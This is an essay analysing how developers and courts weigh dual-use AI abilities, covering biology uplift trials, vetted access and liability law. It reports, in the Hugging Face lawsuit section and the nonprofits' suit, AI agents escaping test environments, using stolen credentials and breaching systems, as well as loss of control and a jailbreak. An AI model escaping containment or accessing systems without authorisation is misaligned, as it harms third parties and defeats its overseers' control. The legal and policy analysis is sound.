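In biology, the best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in 2025, participants attempted tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.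 Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A developer can fairly cite this trial as evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but not as proof that they were no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. More people in the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

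In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used participants' notebooks and conversations to check many people's first guess, that the models didn't help more because laboratory work takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that much of this gap came from bad plans rather than poor hands-on skill, since many people had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do with a workable plan, since people who planned well may also have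 been better at lab work. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released this year.

AI already helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each multiple-choice question. Only ten novices did six of the eight sets of tasks, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

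People with some expertise may be a greater concern than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. By contrast, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

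An attacker needs materials, a place to work and a motive as well as skill, so more skill doesn't lead directly to more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is a guess, but an assessor needs an estimate like it to infer much about harm from an uplift figure.

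The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. Reflection, an American developer, compared its new model with Kimi K3, a rival's model that was already available (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Novices had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, with help from one model or the other. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices, but it also reported that the trial was too small for statistical significance and contained a significant outlier. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect.

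If assessors compare each new model only with a rival's latest model, the baseline shifts with every release. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Assessors should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI.

Developers who count only the risk a new model adds beyond existing models should count its benefits the same way. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of what the new one would, it gives scientists and defenders most of it too.

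### If a rival would build it anyway

A developer may also argue that holding back achieves nothing because somebody else will soon release the same ability. Competitors are indeed close behind. IAPS puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months.

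But the company that releases first makes the ability available seven months sooner, and software makers could have used that time for repairs. Every company can also use the excuse that another would have done the same, even if they would all rather stop together.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and respond to it in the case of sexual deepfakes. They argue that obstacles reduce harm even when a determined person can get round them. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone who kept looking could still find the pirated copies. Many people who make abusive deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, so a small obstacle should stop many of them. Early releases also affect what developers build later. LAION, a huge image dataset, came out in 2022, but its makers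 did not remove known child abuse images until 2024. By then, developers had trained models on it that people still use.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that restraint is pointless, but it has weaknesses. The piracy figures come from search engines, which can hide a website from most of the public, while one developer can only control its own model. When Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2, users mostly ignored that version and used others instead, so the filter may have moved abuse elsewhere without reducing it much. Similarly, after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

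Harm reduction also works best where the harm adds up one victim at a time, because there are far fewer victims if half of the would-be offenders give up. A biological attack might need only one capable group, and the groups that worry people most are the least likely to give up. An obstacle is useful against these groups mainly if it delays them by months or makes them easier to catch.

### Defenders, scientists and the people who decide

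Restrictions on what models can do protect some people but burden others, such as a small hospital that can't get a model to search its own network for flaws, or a scientist whose questions about a virus keep getting refused. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the cybersecurity community has generally concluded that everyone having offensive tools is better than only attackers having them.

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access also diverts money and attention from repairs. Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but the people who fix them already struggle to keep up. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It worries more about who ends up in control. In June 2026, after Amazon warned officials about a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, the White House imposed export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic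 found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew Fable and Mythos for everyone, which showed customers abroad that Washington could cut them off at will.

In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in July 2026 it stayed out of an industry letter defending them. Both Anthropic and Nvidia, which organised the letter and sells chips to nearly everyone, have a commercial interest in their positions.

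These critics are right that restrictions harm some people, but giving everyone the same tool doesn't make attackers and defenders equal. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements, finds that frontier AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. An attacker needs one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to fix every serious one without breaking the system.

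The worry about power also depends on which choice a company makes. If it never trains a model to hack, it has made a decision on its customers' behalf, but it hasn't gained a private ability to hack. If it trains the ability and shares it with partners of its choosing, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, it has the ability itself and decides who else gets it. Vetted access therefore concentrates power more than either general release or leaving the ability out, even though it looks like a compromise between them. That concentration may still be justified, but it is a strong reason to make the company explain whom it lets in and why.

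### Guns, fertiliser and video recorders

People on both sides compare AI with older products. Gunmakers, for example, seldom pay for shootings in the United States, and a developer might ask why it should be treated worse. The reason is mostly political. After a number of cities sued gunmakers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that shields them from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. AI developers have no such law. A gunmaker also can't leave out the ability to shoot and keep the rest of the product, as an AI developer might be able to do with a dangerous capability.

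Fertiliser is a closer comparison because its maker can change the recipe. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the building's owner sued companies that made fertiliser ingredients, arguing that known additives would have made them less explosive. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 1999, partly because the bombers' acts had come between the product and the harm. So a maker can win in court even when a safer recipe exists. Lawmakers can take a different view. The EU now bars the general public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate but lets farmers and other professionals buy it. This kind of vetted access works better for fertiliser than for an AI model whose file anybody can copy.

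The US Supreme Court has dealt with copying technology in three well-known cases.

- In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers taped programmes without permission. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. A company could sell copying equipment without answering for its customers' infringement if the equipment was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.
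- In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had promoted it for piracy, courted former users of the pirate service Napster and made more money the more people used it. They had also made no effort to filter out pirated files, though the Court noted that this alone wouldn't have been enough.
- In *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled for the provider. Knowledge wasn't enough, and the record companies had to show that Cox intended the infringement, either because it encouraged it or because it had tailored its service to it.

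If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, most developers would have a strong defense. A model that finds software flaws has substantial lawful uses. Training it on fifty thousand exercises in attacking computers would show that the company wanted it to have that skill, but not that the company wanted anyone to commit a crime with it.

The comparison breaks down in the making of the product. Copying was what a video recorder was for, and Sony couldn't have removed it and still had something to sell. It also didn't teach the machine which films to copy. A frontier developer selects the material and rewards particular skills, and it can sometimes leave one out while keeping nearly everything else. (Where it can't, because the skill comes with general competence, the comparison with Sony is much better.)

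The stakes are different too. In *Sony*, the justices worried that protecting film studios' copyrights would give the studios control over a whole new technology. People who fear cyberattacks aren't seeking a monopoly on AI, and the victims could lose far more than licence fees. The three cases also concern when a company shares the blame for its customers' wrongs. Whether it designed its own product sensibly is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether it wanted anyone to break the law.

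### What a fair weighing compares

A developer that defends a dual-use ability usually compares a model that has it with one that doesn't, which leaves out the option of giving the ability only to vetted users. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a model whose weights stay private. The benefits and harms include only what the model adds to what people could already do.

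| Option | Benefit | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the ability, with safeguards | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Only vetted users get it | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Nobody gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer could truthfully say that general release does more good than harm and still have picked the wrong option. The ranking changes with the assumptions. If vetting shut out most small hospitals and independent researchers, so that the benefit of vetted access fell to 25, general release would have the higher net benefit, 20 against 15. If the developer published the weights, nobody could vet users, and users could strip out the safeguards. With a benefit of 120 and a harm of 150, publishing would then be worse than leaving the ability out. Nobody can reliably measure the concentration of power that comes with vetted access, but an assessor should at least list it among the harms.

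The right choice depends on the subject. A developer of an open-weight image generator can leave out sexual imagery with little loss to most of its users, so it needs a good reason to include it. In biology, it often makes sense to give only vetted users access to the rare, dangerous facts. In computer security, omitting the ability could deprive defenders of a tool they need, so developers often have to decide who gets it, when, and how much to strengthen it through further training.

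Dual use can justify a training choice, but there is a decent case that developers shouldn't have to give that justification to anyone else. Almost every ability is dual-use, including writing emails. Makers of ordinary dual-use tools such as pencils don't have to justify them, and requiring a developer to defend every skill would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. It would also give the officials who review the paperwork power over what developers may train models to do.

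That is a good argument for a narrow duty, which could cover only abilities that might cause severe harm and that add appreciably to what people can already do. If such an ability came unavoidably with general competence, the developer's explanation could be short. But without any duty, outsiders would have to take the developer's word that it had compared the options, and the developer profits from the most generous one. The assessor must also be able to reject a bad explanation, such as a list of an ability's benefits without a reason why vetted access wouldn't have kept most of them.

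Sony had to give reasons for selling its video recorders, and it won partly on evidence about how people used them. That evidence included testimony from Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter, who was happy for families to tape his programme.

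## Matching the findings to legal duties and remedies

Suppose an assessor finds that a developer trained its model on attack exercises, that the exercises taught the model to carry out attacks, that the company expected this, and that a safer mixture of tasks would have suited nearly all its customers. The company made a bad choice, but a court can act on it only if some law applies. Most of the available laws were designed to deal with injuries, sales or deception, so they reach training indirectly, as part of the explanation for why somebody got hurt or a product was unsafe.

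| Route | What someone must show | How it reaches training | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation, and harm the law compensates | The careless act can be a training choice | Causation; purely financial losses |
| Defective design (US) | A product, a flaw in its design, and an injury | Data and rewards are part of the design | Models that were never released |
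| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage to a private person, and a link between them | As above, with more help on evidence | Business losses; models already on the market |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | An uncommon activity that stays very dangerous even when everyone is careful | Training itself can be the activity | Care often does reduce the risk |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | A court can order a company to change how it works | Courts disagree about products |
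| California's unfair competition law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Training can be the practice | No damages; private plaintiffs must have lost money or property |
| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk whose provider hasn't properly assessed and reduced that risk | The duty covers risks from development | Victims can't use it to claim compensation; it exempts much research before release |
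| Arkansas Act 827 | An image generator without reasonable safeguards | Filtering might count as a safeguard | One state and one kind of product |

### Negligence

Negligence is the most flexible basis for a claim because the careless act can be almost anything, including a choice of training data or rewards. The evidence about foreseeability and safer alternatives helps determine whether the developer was careless.

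If a developer's competitors train their models the same way, that is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. Judge Learned Hand applied this principle in 1932, in a case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

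Causation is a bigger obstacle. A claimant normally has to prove that the developer's carelessness more likely than not made the difference. Suppose the attack exercises raised the success rate of some kind of attack from 40% to 60%. Out of every 60 successful attacks, 40 would have succeeded without the exercises, so the exercises made the difference in a third of them:

(60 − 40) / 60 = 33%

No victim could use those figures to show a more than 50% chance that the training choice caused their harm, so all of them might lose in court even though the choice caused a third of the damage. Victims could win on statistics alone only if the exercises more than doubled the success rate. American courts have struggled with the same problem in cases about toxic chemicals.

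Many victims of hacking also suffer only financial losses, which negligence law often doesn't cover. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because neither they nor their property had suffered physical harm. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, the family of a patient who died as a result would have a much better claim than a nearby café that lost customers.

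### Defective design in the United States

American product liability law is easier to use if a court accepts that an AI model is a product, which isn't certain. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot, which she had brought after her teenage son's suicide.

California also has an unusual rule that helps claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person must first show that a product's design caused the injury, and can then win unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This suits AI because the developer holds the records needed for that comparison.

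People tend to sue over missing safeguards. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* sets out a private plaintiff's claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. The alleged design defect rests particularly on OpenAI's removal of safety measures it had previously thought essential. A claimant who challenged the capability itself would have to identify the data or practice tasks that produced it and show what the model would have been like without them.

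### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Directive into national law. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies the models. Those rules didn't clearly cover software. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most of what they sell.

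The Directive treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant needn't prove carelessness. But only private individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to rely on another law. The Directive also leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect a university that published a model, but a company that gives away weights to attract business would have a weaker claim to it.

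Its rules on evidence deal with the difficulty that only the developer knows how it trained the model.

1. A claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
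3. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

A court could use the first step to obtain a list of training environments, and a developer would need good records to rebut a presumption. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a criminal exploits a defective model, the developer can't use the criminal's role to reduce the victim's compensation.

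Under the state-of-the-art defence, a developer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence therefore doesn't cover an ability that nobody predicted but that ordinary testing would have revealed before release. While a company keeps control of a model, for example by hosting and updating it, it also has to keep up with new knowledge. National governments can withhold the defence in some circumstances.

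The Directive also bars courts from finding a product defective merely because a better one exists. A rival's successful filter would help show what level of safety people could expect, but wouldn't by itself prove a defect. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Someone who uses explosives to demolish a building usually has to pay for damage to the neighbours even if they took every precaution. American courts impose this kind of strict liability only for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous when everybody involved takes reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI should be one of these activities. Only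 a handful of companies train frontier models, although using AI is now common.

Care can often help prevent harm, which weakens the case for strict liability. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner ruled in a case about a railway tank car that had leaked thousands of gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. The clean-up cost nearly a million dollars. He refused to hold the chemical's maker strictly liable, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. In his view, strict liability is useful where care isn't enough, because it makes a company consider moving the activity, doing less of it or giving it up.

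Strict liability bears on a developer's decision about whether to create an ability at all. But if a claimant argues that an inexpensive filter or a better-sealed test environment would have prevented the harm, that supports negligence and undermines strict liability, because it implies that care would have worked. Strict liability also fits criminal misuse badly, since a criminal is not taking reasonable care. It fits best where an AI system causes damage by itself and nobody knows how to prevent that reliably.

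### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as breathing clean air or using a road. Governments like these claims because they can ask a court to stop the conduct and make the company pay to fix the problem, without proving each victim's losses.

Courts disagree about whether public nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The California court relied on the companies' promotion of a use they knew to be hazardous, so merely making a dual-use model probably wouldn't be enough for liability. A government's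 nuisance claim fits better when the danger comes from the developer's own operations, as it does when a factory leaks.

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, which is broad enough to include training. It doesn't provide damages, but the state can seek penalties. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation, such as a campaign group, can meet this condition if it diverted staff time to fight a practice that threatened its mission.

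### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty about training. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, then assess and reduce the risks that could arise from its development, sale or use. "Development" includes training choices. But the Act lets the provider choose the method, so a company can try to comply by filtering requests, without changing its training data.

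The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The provider of a released model has to address risks that began in training. Whether the exemption covers an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory could be argued either way. If an agent is loose on the internet, the developer is arguably testing it in real-world conditions, even if it didn't mean to.

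Arkansas has a much narrower law on deepfake images, Act 827 of 2025, which can apply to the maker of an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards. A prompt filter might be a reasonable safeguard for a generator that runs on the company's own servers, but it would be nearly useless for an open-weight generator because users could delete it. A court might therefore ask why the developer of an open-weight generator hadn't filtered the training data.

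### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach its servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

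Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the nuisance and unfair competition laws. His allegations appear in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI can contest them in court.

One allegation in the complaint's introduction is directly about training. Bonta says that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse anything, and testers have to remove refusals to find out what a model can do. Leaving out safeguards during development is reasonable if the company contains the model some other way.

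Most of Bonta's other allegations concern containment. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that over several weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, which could range from opening a forbidden web page to attacking a company.

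The introduction describes the models' hacking skill as a danger but doesn't argue that OpenAI should have trained them without it. If Bonta wins on these allegations, he will establish that a developer must contain a dangerous model while working on it. To make a stronger case about training, he could use OpenAI's own evidence that some of its reward schemes had accidentally reinforced the behaviour.

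OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI took the problem seriously, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. A fuller version of the statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), adds that the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one and had notified affected organisations. Those steps are to OpenAI's credit, though they came after the attack. The point about other labs may persuade people that the suit is unfair, but as a legal defence it resembles the tug owners' argument about radios, and it also suggests that the problem was widely known.

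### The suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits filed a far more ambitious suit in the same court on 12 November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The case is *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*.

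Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are building AI that improves itself and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

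The plaintiffs in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about 25%. They allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that these systems are already breaking the law by themselves, for example by gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

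The plaintiffs challenge development as a whole, so they don't have to trace an ability to a dataset or a set of practice tasks. But they must persuade a judge that the whole activity is unlawful, even though the same companies also sell products that hundreds of millions of people use. An executive's forecast is good evidence that he knew of a risk, but much weaker evidence that any particular training run will cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't distinguish a carefully planned run from a reckless one. The plaintiffs also have to show their own loss, and they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the companies' models.

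Meta declined to comment and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). None had filed an answer in court by 13 November.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida wants a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Claims Journal reports that eight other states want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they follow human values. Florida's condition is easier to satisfy, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model follows human values.

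After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models, but the request does not appear to have caused the pause. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September, about a week before Stan's report, and explained that a research model had gained limited internet access.

### Which remedies would change a training decision

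A remedy that comes after an injury can still influence training if the developer expects it and takes it seriously. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when a company understands its risks better than a regulator could, but that regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for the harm or victims would struggle to sue. All of these conditions apply to frontier training, which supports his view that using both is often best.

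| Remedy | When the developer feels it | Would it change a training decision in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | After an injury and a lawsuit | Only if victims can prove causation and the company can pay |
| Penalties | After a breach, with or without a victim | Yes, if they are large and likely |
| Court orders | Usually after a breach | Yes for later models, if the order covers training |
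| Mandatory audit | Before or during training, if the law sets it then | Yes, if somebody can act on the findings |
| Compulsory insurance | When the company buys cover | Yes, if the price depends on what it trains |

Compensation is the least reliable remedy. When the exercises cause a third of successful attacks, every victim may lose in court, so the company has no financial reason to drop the exercises. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however large the disaster. Weil suggests letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that a company pays something for the risk while it still has money. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case. But a jury would have to put a price on a disaster that didn't happen, and the company's experts would have a strong argument that any figure was guesswork.

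Penalties depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is easier to predict and large enough to matter to any company.

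A court order can change training directly, but only if it is specific enough to obey. A judge could order OpenAI to keep models with strong hacking skills off the internet during training, have an outsider check the isolation, and record who approved each set of attack exercises. An order not to develop dangerous models would be too vague to follow. California's suit mostly seeks orders about containment, so OpenAI could comply fully and keep training models to have the same abilities.

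An audit at the planning stage is the remedy most likely to catch a bad training choice before it has effects. The auditor can ask why the company wants to train on fifty thousand attack exercises while they are still easy to remove. Somebody must have the power to delay the run if the answer is poor, and an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace may be reluctant to use it.

Compulsory insurance could work earlier still. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL because they wanted to know which electrical goods would start fires. An AI insurer could likewise charge less to a company that filtered its biology training data. But AI catastrophes, unlike fires, are too rare for insurers to learn what causes them. The nonprofits quote a filing with the US financial regulator in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to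 cover a catastrophic AI incident. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

Nuclear accident insurance offers a partial solution. Under a 1957 American law, each plant buys private insurance, and all the plants share the cost if an accident exceeds it. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits what the industry owes beyond that. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to care how the others train their models. But a liability limit would leave the public to bear the worst losses, so the pool would also need safety rules, as nuclear power has.

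### Research, judges and foreign competitors

Researchers have good reason to worry about badly drafted duties. An outright ban on removing safeguards would also outlaw the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. A duty to contain the model during those tests would avoid this. The nonprofits' freeze would restrict safety research more, because some problems appear only in the most capable models, though researchers could still study existing models.

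Judges aren't machine-learning experts, and training plans change much faster than court cases move. Supervising a company's training for years would also differ from deciding hard technical disputes about drugs or aircraft, which courts usually do after an accident, with experts on both sides. Oklahoma's Supreme Court raised a similar objection in the opioid case, saying that a trial judge had taken on policy questions that belonged to the other branches of government. It is therefore better for a judge to order a process, such as an independent check before each training run, than to choose the training data.

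The strength of the objection about foreign competitors depends on the remedy. Liability for harm applies to foreign companies that sell in the same market, and the EU Directive lets victims claim from an importer when the manufacturer is outside Europe. An order to stop training binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction. If a California judge ordered five American developers to stop training, Chinese developers would continue, and anyone could download the Chinese models' open weights. The objection is therefore strong against a freeze ordered by one state's court, but much weaker against a requirement to secure test environments, which costs little compared with training and also protects the developer's own computers.

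### Pre-emption, new liability laws and shields

Congress could override much of this, because valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI rules without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Federal Communications Commission was already considering whether it could override them. California's attorney general joined 23 others in objecting to the Commission's plan, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

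In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House of Representatives. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The ban on state laws would threaten any state law about how companies train models. Negligence and nuisance claims might survive because they don't target AI, but developers would surely argue that a lawsuit over training has the same effect as a law that does.

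The Supreme Court has accepted that sort of argument before. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Court held that federal approval of the device blocked his claims over its design, because the statute barred additional state "requirements" and a jury's verdict can impose one. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warning label, because Congress hadn't shown that it wanted to prevent such suits. The wording of a federal AI law could therefore determine whether victims can sue.

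Those words matter especially for a bill that senators were drafting in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. A design duty would apply to training more directly than anything in current American law. But if the bill also displaced state lawsuits, a developer whose model had passed the government's tests might be as well protected from them as Medtronic was.

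Some other proposals would make it easier to sue developers, and others would make it harder. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to help injured people claim damages from developers. The AI LEAD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish technical details about them. That trade is reasonable for a doctor's mistake with a well-documented tool, but it would be a poor one for a dangerous ability because the victims would be strangers who never agreed to rely on the doctor or the model.

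In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety plan and a shutdown mechanism before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

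## A worked assessment: the hacking ability of Anthropic's 2026 models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at breaking into software, and decided not to sell it to the public. It released several more models over the next few months and described the training of nearly every one differently. Outsiders can therefore compare the training choices Anthropic described with how well each model hacks.

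An assessor can mark the answer to each of the seven questions as established, disputed or unknown. An answer is established if outsiders can check it or nobody has a good reason to doubt it. It is disputed if informed people disagree about what the evidence means, and unknown if only Anthropic's records could settle it.

The easiest question is whether Anthropic's responsibility begins at training, and the answer is an established yes. Anthropic chose the data, the practice tasks and the rewards. Its staff were using the model by late February, so Anthropic was already responsible for a risk before any outsider had access.

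### What Anthropic chose

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skills. It attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model much better at repairing flaws.

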